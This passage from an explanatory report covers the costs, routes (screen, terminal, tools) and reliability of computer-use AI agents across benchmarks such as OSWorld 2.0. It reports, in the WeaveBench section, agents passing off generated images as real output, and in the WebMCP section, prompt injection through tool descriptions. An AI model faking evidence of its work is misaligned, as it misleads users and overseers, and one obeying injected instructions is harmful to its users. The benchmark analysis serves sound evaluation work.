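Better caching might have reduced these bills. Opus 4.8's input cost about $67 per task. At the cached price of $0.50 per million tokens, $67 would buy 134 million tokens, or 1.3 million for each of the 103 requests in an average task. That is more than the model can accept in one request, so the estimate must include a good part of the input at a higher rate.

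Actual costs grew less steeply than the formula predicts. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists the cost of running the whole benchmark under different step limits. When the limit doubled from 150 to 300 steps, the total rose from about $1,030 to $2,470 for Opus 4.7 and from $87 to $182 for MiniMax M3. The formula would give a fourfold increase if every run reached its limit and the harness re-sent the whole history at every step. Some runs end early, and trimming or caching the history also slows the growth.

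### The cost of the machine

An agent also needs a computer to work on. *OSWorld 2.0* used virtual machines rented from Amazon Web Services and sent web traffic through a proxy. Anthropic's hosted agent service charges $0.08 per hour of running time on top of the tokens, so 1.6 hours would cost $0.13. A virtual machine with a full desktop may well cost more. At ten times that rate, it would add $1.28 to a task, which is less than 2% of the bill for Opus 4.8 but more than half of the bill for MiniMax M3.

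### Why each extra point costs more

On the leaderboard, the return on a higher step limit can fall quickly. With single actions and a limit of 150 steps, Opus 4.7 completed five of the 108 tasks. With 300 steps it completed 14, and the nine extra successes cost about $1,440, or $160 each. Raising the limit to 500 added one more success for about $1,400. A difference of one task could be luck, so the real return on those last 200 steps might be somewhat better, or zero. GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks at all three limits, though its cost rose by $870 between 150 and 300 steps.

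More reasoning doesn't always raise the completion rate either. Sonnet 4.6 cost $14.40 per task at medium effort and completed 9.3% of tasks. At maximum effort it cost $22.30 per task and completed 8.3%, though its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports a similar pattern across models, measured in output tokens. GPT-5.5 needed a few thousand tokens for each percentage point of completion, while the two Opus models needed roughly 25,000 to 30,000 for each additional point. But output tokens are a poor guide to spending when input tokens make up most of the bill, and the cost in dollars rises later. Going from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 with batching costs about $1.60 per attempt for each extra point, slightly less than GPT-5.5's average of $2 per point. Going from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 costs about $16 for each extra point.

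This is partly because agents complete the easier tasks first. The remaining tasks tend to be longer, and their late steps are the most expensive because the history has grown. An agent can also satisfy many of a task's checks cheaply and still miss one. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had nearly the same partial score, 49.5% and 48.9%, although Opus wrote four times as much. The extra work went into details that decide whether a task counts as complete.

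A user who can't tell in advance which tasks need maximum effort also pays for it on tasks the agent would have completed at a lower setting and on tasks it will fail at any setting. If maximum effort adds $10 to the cost of each of 100 tasks and two more tasks succeed, each additional success costs $500.

### Have newer models become cheaper?

Simular, which has a product to sell, published the best comparison for models released after Opus 4.8. *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5 at $23.70 per *OSWorld 2.0* task and GPT-5.6 Sol at $26.62. Opus 5 has the same list price as Opus 4.8, so if its cost per task is lower than the $72.40 for Opus 4.8, it must use fewer tokens or cache more of them. Simular and the benchmark's researchers may also have estimated costs differently.

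Simular reports a cost of $15.70 for its agent, Sai, which combines several models. Sai makes about a third fewer model calls than a single model, partly because it plans in code. It also keeps the beginning of each request unchanged for as long as possible so that caching works, then summarises the history to shorten it. Cheaper specialist models handle jobs that don't need the full context, such as finding a button.

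Sai completed 28.25% of tasks at a cost of about $56 per completed task, compared with 23.14% and about $115 for Sol. Opus 5 would cost about $75 per completed task if it completed 31.4% of tasks, as in one run on the leaderboard.

In October, Simular published a better result for Sai on OSWorld 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark. Sai completed 41.7% of tasks at $14.34 per task. That is about $34 per completed task, or a break-even wage of $21 an hour if the revised tasks take people as long as the originals. Most of the improvement probably came from the revision. The leaderboard has a second result for Opus 5 at maximum effort, with 44.3% of tasks completed and a partial score that matches the one Simular quotes for OSWorld 2.1. Opus 5 therefore appears to have gained about 13 points from the change of version, nearly as much as Sai gained. Steel.dev's *Leaderboard*, which collects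 results from several sources, warns against comparing results across versions for this reason. It also notes that Simular co-authored the benchmark.

Token prices for the autumn 2026 models are easier to find than costs per task. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol. Astra would have to use roughly half as many tokens as Sol for a task to cost the same. OpenAI reported shorter times for Astra, which suggest that it does much less work, but those times don't show how many tokens it read.

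Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1 for both input and output tokens, and its partial score on the offline OSWorld 2.1 tasks is 89.3%, up from 83.5%. Opus 5.5 scores 87.2% on the same tasks at half of Fable 5.2's token price. If the two models use similar numbers of tokens, Opus 5.5 is the better value for most screen work, because Fable 5.2 would cost twice as much for about two more points.

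## When is it better to avoid the screen?

An agent can often avoid the screen by calling a program's API, typing commands, editing files directly or using tools built for it. These methods avoid the wait for a model to study a new screenshot before each click, so they should be faster and cheaper than using the screen. In studies that run the same tasks by different methods, they mostly do cost less per attempt. Whether they also cost less per finished task depends on how much of the task they cover.

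### The same office tasks by three routes

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 tasks in three business systems (ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext). One agent worked in a browser, using screenshots and the accessibility tree. Another typed commands in a terminal and wrote its own calls to each system's API. A third chose from a list of ready-made tools, which it reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software.

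In one task, agents had to order an iPad Pro from a company catalogue. The agent with ready-made tools found the iPad but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. The browser agent reached the right page but misread its layout and never completed the order. The terminal agent made formatting errors and tried API addresses that didn't exist, but it corrected these mistakes and placed the order at about a tenth of the browser agent's cost.

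The table shows the share of tasks completed and the average cost per attempt.

| Model | Browser | Terminal | Ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

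The browser cost roughly two to eight times as much as the terminal, and only Gemini's success rate differed much between the two. Ready-made tools were cheap per attempt but failed so often that the saving could disappear. With GPT-5.4, dividing cost by success rate gives about $0.59 per completed task for both the tools and the browser, and $0.26 for the terminal.

The tools failed mainly because they didn't cover the tasks. On ServiceNow, agents had 83 narrow tools and completed only 11.5 to 18.5% of tasks. Tool agents came closest to the other agents on ERPNext, where they had seven tools that could create, read, change or delete any type of record. Adding a single general tool for calling the API nearly closed the gap.

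Bechard and colleagues work at ServiceNow, but they adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from benchmarks for browser agents, so the choice of tasks probably didn't favour the terminal. The choice of software did favour it, because all three systems have extensive APIs and most of the tasks needed only a few calls.

### When the commands are incomplete

Desktop programs often have less complete sets of commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents using the graphical user interface with agents using the command-line interface on 440 tasks in 18 programs. Both received the same instructions and starting files, and the same scripts checked their results. The command-line agents had to use an existing set of commands for each program and could not edit files directly.

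In the table, the last column divides the average time by the success rate, so it includes time spent on failed attempts.

| Model and route | Tasks completed | Time per attempt | Time per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, screen | 59.1% | 456 s | 771 s |
| GPT-5.4, commands | 24.3% | 254 s | 1,047 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screen | 55.9% | 346 s | 620 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7, commands | 24.3% | 249 s | 1,024 s |
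| Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen | 49.1% | 245 s | 500 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, commands | 25.2% | 209 s | 828 s |
| GPT-5.5, commands | 48.2% | 188 s | 390 s |
| GPT-5.5, commands with gaps filled | 69.3% | 163 s | 235 s |

Each of the three models tested with both commands and the screen was faster per attempt with commands, but slower per completed task. The existing commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the benchmark's checks. In the audio editor Audacity, for example, every screen agent added four chapter labels to a recording, and every command-line agent failed. The reverse happened with a four-page diagram in draw.io. Commands could create the pages, shapes and connecting lines directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps partway through.

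Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 repair and extend the commands, which raised its success rate from 48.2% to 69.3%. The higher figure is an upper limit, because the benchmark's own checks determined which commands to add. Even with the additions, the agent completed only 35.3% of tasks in Chrome, compared with 88.2% for GPT-5.4 using the screen, and it also remained behind on spreadsheets.

Screen agents failed for other reasons. In 80 sampled failures, 61% involved carrying out a procedure wrongly or incompletely, and 39% involved not finding the right control. On 176 tasks, written instructions with the menu paths and the order of actions cut GPT-5.4's average time from 397 to 315 seconds but barely changed its success rate, which went from 59.7% to 60.2%. Knowing the procedure saved the agent some searching, but it still had to carry out a long series of clicks without a mistake.

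Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from *OpenComputer* (2026), which found a similar trade-off. On 343 tasks suited to both the screen and the command line, screen agents completed more tasks than the command-line agent Claude Code but took longer. They averaged 288 seconds with GPT-5.4 and 622 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 141 for Claude Code.

On 45 phone tasks in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), command-line agents scored 27 to 47 percentage points higher than screen agents and took about half as many steps. But the researchers had selected these tasks to favour commands, with jobs such as changing many items at once or filtering by several conditions. The models also weren't matched, since the screen agents used models with no more than about 32 billion parameters, while one of the command-line agents used GPT-5.3 Codex, a leading commercial model.

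In November, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran a fairer test of the screen itself in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, giving agents the same operations by screen and by API. The tasks included moving through a simulated building and marking objects in a video. The same Gemini models' scores by the two routes were within four points of each other on all four sets of tasks, and the screen was ahead on two. This suggests that, at least for recent models, much of the difference in success between routes comes from what each route lets the agent do. However, the researchers built these screens for the agent, so ordinary software may be harder to use. They also acknowledge that efficiency may differ, and their comparison doesn't include times or costs.

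### What batching saves

An agent can also keep using the screen but look at it less often. Abhyankar and colleagues grouped actions in their human solutions when a single screenshot showed everything needed to perform them. For example, clicking a spreadsheet cell, typing a formula and filling the column can form one group. Grouping reduced the average spreadsheet task from 13.2 steps to 4.5, but the average Chrome task only from 5.8 to 4.3, because a click in a browser often opens a page or window that the agent has to see before it can continue.

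These figures show how many looks at the screen an agent could avoid with perfect batching if it performed exactly the same actions as before, which real agents don't. In *OSWorld 2.0*, batching cut Claude Opus 4.8's average from 190 steps to 103 (46%), but its cost fell only from $76.10 to $72.40 (5%).

| Average per task | Opus 4.8, single actions | Opus 4.8, batched | Opus 4.7, single actions | Opus 4.7, batched |
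|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 190 | 103 | 318 | 161 |
| Actions | 190 | 482 | 318 | 597 |
| Output tokens | 259,500 | 224,000 | 150,500 | 150,000 |
| Cost | $76.10 | $72.40 | $35.80 | $33.60 |

The two savings differ because Opus 4.8 performed two and a half times as many actions when it could batch them. Each action adds to the history that the model rereads, even if the agent makes fewer requests. The formula for an uncached history gives two rough estimates of the effect. The model would have read about 70% fewer input tokens if each batch had added only as much as a single action, and about 37% more if every action in a batch had added as much as it did without batching. The actual result lies between the two. The reduction in output tokens saved only about $0.90.

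The cost per action fell from about $0.40 to $0.15. The extra actions may have been useful, because Opus 4.8's partial score rose from 49.3% to 54.8%. But it completed only about two more tasks out of 108, which could be luck. Opus 4.7 completed about five more, but its partial score didn't improve. For now, the clearest benefit of batching is that the agent makes fewer requests and so waits for the model less often.

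### Where going round the screen fails

In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the visual interface. GPT-5.5 also scored zero on fewer tasks (19%, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7). However, editing a file directly can produce a result that looks right but doesn't do what the user needs.

In a task that required adding approved purchases to a workbook, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval recorded in another system, so neither approach was enough. In a presentation task that required a Morph transition, which animates the change from one slide to the next, GPT-5.5 generated a series of images instead. In a video task, it tried to make footage that resembled the target but didn't build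 the required editing timeline. Someone who opened such a project to make a small change would not find the parts they needed to edit.

Switching between styles without settling on one also seems to hurt performance. MiniMax M3 did this more than the other models in the analysis and scored zero on 45% of tasks. But it is also a weaker model, so the switching may be a result of failure as much as a cause.

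An agent that avoids the screen sometimes can't tell that it has failed. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, and the terminal agent in Bechard and colleagues' study found what looked like the right API address for this. The server returned a success response, but nothing changed, because the feature depends on cookies in the browser. The terminal agent failed every task of this kind, while the browser agent needed two clicks to switch users.

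Agents may also invent the evidence that a visual task requires. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 tasks that require both the screen and commands, such as spotting errors on a monitoring dashboard, correcting the server's settings and checking the dashboard again. In 17.6% of failed runs by three leading models, the main fault was a generated picture that the agent passed off as real output. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of tasks when an AI judge saw only the final files, but 33.3% when the judge also examined how the agent had produced them. A benchmark that checks only final files may therefore make avoiding the screen look more successful than it is.

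### Software with no other way in

The main argument for using the screen is that it gives agents access to more software. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that command-line agents can work only with software that has an API or accepts typed commands. It cites a 2018 estimate that 60 to 80% of business workflows are available only through graphical interfaces. The share may be lower now, because companies have since gained a reason to build connections for AI agents.

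Even a good API may not cover everything the software can do. ServiceNow's public API, for example, has no equivalent to its drag-and-drop editor for building automated workflows. Bechard and colleagues consider such cases uncommon and advise developers to start with a terminal agent and use a browser only where it is more direct. The screen can also show things that a command's output leaves out, such as a greyed-out button or a warning in red.

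Agents usually complete more tasks when they have tools or a command line as well as the screen, though the gain varies widely. In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents completed 70.7% of tasks with the screen alone, 53.2% with tools alone and 75.1% with both. Li and colleagues cite a smaller gain on OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with added tools, where success rose from 40.1% to 43.3%. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), the paper's own agent gained about 17 percentage points, completing 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks when it had a command line as well as the screen.

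The most extreme result is from *WeaveBench*, where Opus 4.7 completed 1.8% of tasks with the screen alone, 3.5% with commands alone and 35.1% with both. Li and colleagues included only tasks that need both, so the result shows that such tasks exist, not how common they are. They also report that on the original OSWorld, the best-known test of screen control, an agent that never saw the screen was as accurate as a screen agent with the same model and took half as many steps.

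An agent that can use both the terminal and the browser still has to choose between them. On ServiceNow, the terminal agent using Sonnet 4.6 completed 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent completed 51 that the terminal agent failed. An agent that always chose the better route would have completed 89.1% of the tasks. With access to both, Sonnet completed 72.1%, slightly less than with either alone, and cost about four times as much as with the terminal alone. It used the browser for 82% of its calls, although it was instructed to prefer the terminal for work on data. Opus 4.6 chose better and completed 83.0%, the best result on that platform, but still cost more than with the terminal alone.

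### Websites that offer tools and websites that refuse agents

Some websites now let browser agents bypass the screen. WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to a visiting agent, each with a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. For example, a shop could offer a tool for searching its stock, which the agent could call instead of typing into the search box and reading the results from a screenshot. The website decides which tools to provide, so an agent may still have to use the screen for tasks they don't cover.

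An agent that calls a website's tools through WebMCP instead of looking at its pages is still exposed to prompt injection. The model reads a tool's description and replies as text, and either could contain injected instructions. *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026) reports a warning in guidance for Google's Chrome browser that attackers can manipulate agents through the tools the agents are meant to trust.

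Other websites try to keep agents out, and Amazon has gone to court to do so. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. The public dispute between the two companies began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the agent from shopping on its site.

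On August 4, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer-hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

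Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. Perplexity's agent may therefore shop on Amazon for now, but the underlying lawsuit was still continuing after the August ruling, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

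The court was deciding whether to keep a temporary order, not who wins the case, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agents. Lifting the order also doesn't oblige Amazon to let agents in. Websites can still try to detect and block them, so an agent that uses the screen may not get through.

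## How often do agents finish a task, and can they do it again?

By August 2026, the best agents completed 86 to 90% of the short tasks in OSWorld, compared with about 72% for people. On the long workflows of *OSWorld 2.0*, the highest published completion rate is 44%, and the best result clearly comparable with earlier ones is about 31%. Most of these scores come from a single run. When researchers had agents repeat the same tasks, the agents succeeded every time on some, never on others, and only sometimes on the rest.

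### Short tasks

The human figure comes from students who were new to the software, so it doesn't measure how well skilled office workers would do. GPT-5.4 passed it in March 2026, scoring 75% against 72.4% for people, according to Future Humanism (2026). Simular's Agent S3 had reached 72.6% in December 2025 by attempting each task ten times and picking the best attempt.

The December result appears in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the benchmark team's own records. The table shows some of the others.

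| Agent | Date | Step limit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | July 2025 | 50 | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 100 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 100 | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 100 | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 100 | 86.0% |
| Intelligence Indeed's agent | July 2026 | 100 | 90.2% |

Intelligence Indeed's agent could run code as well as click, while the Claude models in the table worked only through the screen. The step limit also affects completion rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks when limited to 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

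Small differences on this list may be luck, because nearly all of its entries rest on a single run. The list gives those entries a standard deviation of 0.0, but measuring variation takes more than one run. Agent S3 with GPT-5, which was run ten times, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Every result in the table, except possibly the oldest, would need more runs to confirm it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that the benchmark's team keeps revising the task instructions, which makes comparisons over time uncertain. The human baseline was measured before a major revision in July 2025.

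### Long workflows

An agent can score high on OSWorld and still fail most longer tasks. MiniMax M3 completed 75.2% of OSWorld's short tasks, more than the students did, but only 4.6% of the longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*.

Companies often advertise partial scores on the newer test, which are much higher than binary completion rates. Epoch AI charts only binary completion. The table lists the two measures separately and gives the conditions of each run.

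| Model | Conditions | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 release, run by the benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Independent run by Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Independent run by Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | August release, run by Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August release, with tasks and grading modified by Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
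| Claude Opus 5, higher result | Probably the revised OSWorld 2.1 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline tasks only, run by OpenAI | not given | 72.6% |

Both results for Opus 5 come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard as of December 5, 2026, and both used maximum effort and batching. The leaderboard doesn't explain the gap, but the higher result probably belongs to OSWorld 2.1. The higher result is unlikely to be from one complete run, because no whole number of the 108 tasks gives that score: 47 would be 43.5% and 48 would be 44.4%. It may exclude tasks that didn't run properly.

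Between June and the end of summer, the best completion rate rose from 20.6% to between 31% and 44%, depending on the version of the test. Even the lower figure is a large gain in a few months. The test has only 108 tasks, so a score of 44% has a margin of error of about nine points either way as an estimate of performance on similar work. In Opus 5's higher set of results, a run at extra-high effort also completed fewer tasks (33.3%) than a run at high effort (36.9%).

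Fable 5.1's score is hard to compare with others for a different reason. Anthropic's launch table, reproduced by Tabbit, gives Opus 5 a partial score of 75.4%. Steel lists a five-run average of 70.6% that Anthropic published earlier for the same model. If the modified tasks and grading account for the difference, they raised Opus 5's score by about five points. The same table gives Opus 5 a binary score of 39.6%, two points below Fable 5.1's.

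GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on the offline tasks, so it can't be compared with the 44.3%. OpenAI put Opus 5 at 70.2% on the same tasks. Astra's likely completion rate is hard to infer from its partial score, because agents with nearly equal partial scores can complete different shares of tasks. Simular's Sai completed 28.3% with a partial score of 73.0%, while Opus 5 at extra-high effort completed 33.3% with a partial score of 73.1%.

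### The newest models

Most results for the models of autumn 2026 are partial scores on the offline tasks. Steel lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 70.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2%. Google reported Argon's best of three runs, which makes the model look better than an average would. Anthropic's 89.3% for Fable 5.2, released in November, is also a partial score on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1.

In early December, the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard had no entry for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Its host, Snorkel AI, lists both on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a test of long professional tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% and Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%. Those scores are only indirect evidence of how well agents use graphical software, because it is the main tool in just 34% of the test's public tasks and agents can also use commands, code and APIs.

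The step limit also affects partial scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists the company's own agent, Navigator n2, at 45.5% with a limit of 150 steps, 62.0% with 300 and 65.2% with 500.

### Longer tasks fail more often

Completion rates fall steeply as tasks get longer. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. Partial scores stayed high on long tasks, so the agents still did much of the work.

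Tasks can be difficult for reasons other than length. The researchers sorted tasks by how long they take a person and by the average partial score of five models. A task counted as hard for agents if that average was below 0.3 and easy if it was above 0.7.

| Human time | Share of tasks hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

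Only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for agents. A person can easily close a moving pop-up or notice that a video edit has gone wrong, but an agent working from occasional screenshots often can't. The percentages for this group are all multiples of one ninth, so it may have contained only nine tasks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that success on software tasks depends mainly on how long the tasks take a person. *OSWorld 2.0* finds that this is only partly true of computer-use tasks. Agents used more steps on tasks that take people longer, but their success also depended on what they had to see and how quickly they had to react.

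### What goes wrong

Most agent failures in *OSWorld 2.0* came from losing track of the task, not from clicking or writing code. Some agents lost constraints the user had stated at the start, such as a file format or a file-naming rule. Others missed updates. In a purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a different request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors, but agents kept to the decisions they had already made.

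Agents also guessed when they should have asked. One task is to fill in a student visa application for a simulated user who has not supplied the financial evidence. The agent can ask the user for it, but the weaker agents submitted the form without it.

Agents also often failed because they skipped checks. In the expense-claim task, an agent could consult the right sources and still submit a claim with wrong fields or a missing document. In a task using FreeCAD, a design program, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry.

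Agents spent little effort on finding and fixing such mistakes. The researchers divided runs into windows of five steps and labelled what the agent was doing in each. Checking results took up 9.8% of the windows, and recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% for each model they analysed. These agents left most tasks unfinished or wrong, so a lack of mistakes does not explain how little time they spent on repairs.

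The leading models had different weaknesses. On tasks that require exact visual layout, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2% and Opus 4.7 had 43.9%. On tasks where the agent should ask the user something, Opus 4.7 led 52.0% to 43.1%, though there were only six such tasks. All these results come from one run per task, on models that their makers have since replaced.

Failures on shorter tasks look similar. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 122 to be genuine failures and classified each by the earliest mistake that made the run fail.

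| Earliest decisive mistake | Share of genuine failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating an action without noticing that it has no effect | 29.5% |
| Planning in circles | 16.4% |
| Violating the instructions | 14.8% |
| Clicking the wrong place or control | 7.4% |
| Stopping too early | 6.6% |
| Other or unclear | 25.4% |

In one run on ServiceNow, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". A harness could catch many such loops without another model call by checking for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. Dong and colleagues haven't tested such a detector, and they caution that it might flag an agent as stuck when the page is just slow.

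The small share for wrong clicks seems to conflict with the finding by Abhyankar and colleagues that bad grounding caused most of GTA1's wasted steps. Differences in labeling may explain part of this. If an agent misses a target 18 times, one reviewer might blame the clicks and another the agent's failure to notice. The two AI judges in the audit agreed only moderately on these categories. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement.

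### Do small errors add up?

A common explanation for failure on long tasks is that small errors accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, each step is independent of the others, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing *N* steps is then

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ᴺ.

If the agent's chance of getting each step right (*p*) is 99%, it completes 74% of 30-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks. To complete 90% of the 300-step tasks, it would have to make no more than about one error in 2,850 steps.

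The calculation shows that an error rate that is hard to notice in a short demonstration can cause a long task to fail, but it is too simple to predict how real agents perform.

An agent's chance of finishing a long task depends on how often it corrects its errors, as well as how often it makes them. An agent that clicks the wrong menu can usually close the menu and try again. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but corrects half of them, its chance of completing 300 steps is 22%. If it corrects 90% of them, the chance is 74%. The lack of effort on repair therefore matters a great deal.

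Some steps also matter more than others. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 performed about two and a half times as many actions per task with batching as without it. If every action carried the same risk of failure, its completion rate would have dropped from 18.5% to about 1.4%, but it rose to 20.6%. Most of the additional actions evidently carried little risk, or helped.

Errors cluster in some tasks rather than occurring independently. Each task has about 27 checks, and Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available points on average. If it had the same independent chance of passing every check, it would complete about one task in a thousand. It actually completed 41.7% of tasks, because it passed every check on some and missed many on others.

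A few decisions can determine whether a run succeeds. An agent that misreads the budget at step 5 of a 300-step run will fail even if it carries out every later step perfectly, and it may well make the same mistake on the next attempt. Only running the same task several times will show whether it does.

### Running the same task again

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Pass@k is useful when someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest, while pass^k is more relevant for recurring work that nobody will check, such as a weekly report.

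To estimate Pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times and count its successes, *c*. They then average the following over all tasks:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successful ones, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n* runs. For example, if an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, there are 56 ways to choose three successful runs and 120 ways to choose any three. The task therefore contributes 56/120, or about 0.47, to Pass^3. When *k* equals *n*, Pass^k is the share of tasks on which every run succeeded.

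The main evidence is *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026), a study based on OSWorld. Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore failed at least once on more than half of the tasks it was able to solve.

The agent's average success rate was around 60%. If every run were independent and had a 60% chance of success, the agent would have solved nearly all tasks at least once and fewer than 1% of them ten times in a row. The actual results were much more polarised, because some tasks are easy for this agent and others are nearly impossible.

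Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were also concentrated in particular tasks. It succeeded in 70.2% of runs and completed 61.2% of tasks in all three attempts. If runs were independent and every task had the same chance of success, it would have completed only about 35% of tasks (0.702³) all three times.

These two numbers also give a range for how many tasks had mixed results. The remaining 9 points of Sonnet's average must come from tasks it solved once or twice in three runs. Those were 13.5% of all tasks if it solved each of them twice, and 27% if it solved each only once. Sonnet failed all three runs on the other 12 to 25%.

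One success is therefore good evidence of more. After a first success, the chance that the next two runs both succeed is 87% (61.2 divided by 70.2), compared with 49% if runs were independent. For Agent S3 with GPT-5, the same calculation gives 79%. These figures apply to repeats of exactly the same task from the same starting point, whereas a user's next expense claim will have different receipts.

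Trying again helps with the tasks in the middle group, but after four failures, a fifth attempt is probably a waste of money.

The study doesn't cover the models that now lead the benchmarks, but we can use a model's average score to estimate a range for its Pass^3, the share of tasks it completes in all three runs. Fable 5 failed 14% of the OSWorld tasks in its one run. If it fails 14% in every run, it will fail between 14% and 42% of tasks at least once in three runs, depending on how many of the same tasks it fails each time. Its Pass^3 would therefore be between 58% and 86%. For a model that completes 44% of tasks in every run, the range is 0 to 44%.

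### Why results differ between runs

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested several possible causes, with three runs per task in each condition.

One possible cause of the inconsistency was that language models normally draw each token at random from a list of likely ones. The researchers switched this off in three smaller open models and ensured that the same input always produced the same output. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 12.5 to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6% for Qwen.

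Even when they no longer made random choices, all three models succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, presumably because the computer behaved slightly differently each time, for example by opening a window a moment later. Giving each model a fixed plan to follow in every run brought Qwen back to 21.9%, about where it had started. OpenCUA reached 18.8%, and UI-TARS-1.5 dropped to 16.9%. Randomness therefore isn't the main problem, and some of it may help an agent recover when it gets stuck.

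The next test made cosmetic changes to the screen that were irrelevant to the task. To test whether clearer instructions helped, the researchers then rewrote each task to state exactly what the checking script would look for, without giving away the solution. In a further test, a simulated user responded to failed attempts and the agent could retry up to five times. The table gives the share of tasks completed three times out of three.

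| Condition | GPT-5 with Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, learning only that an attempt had failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
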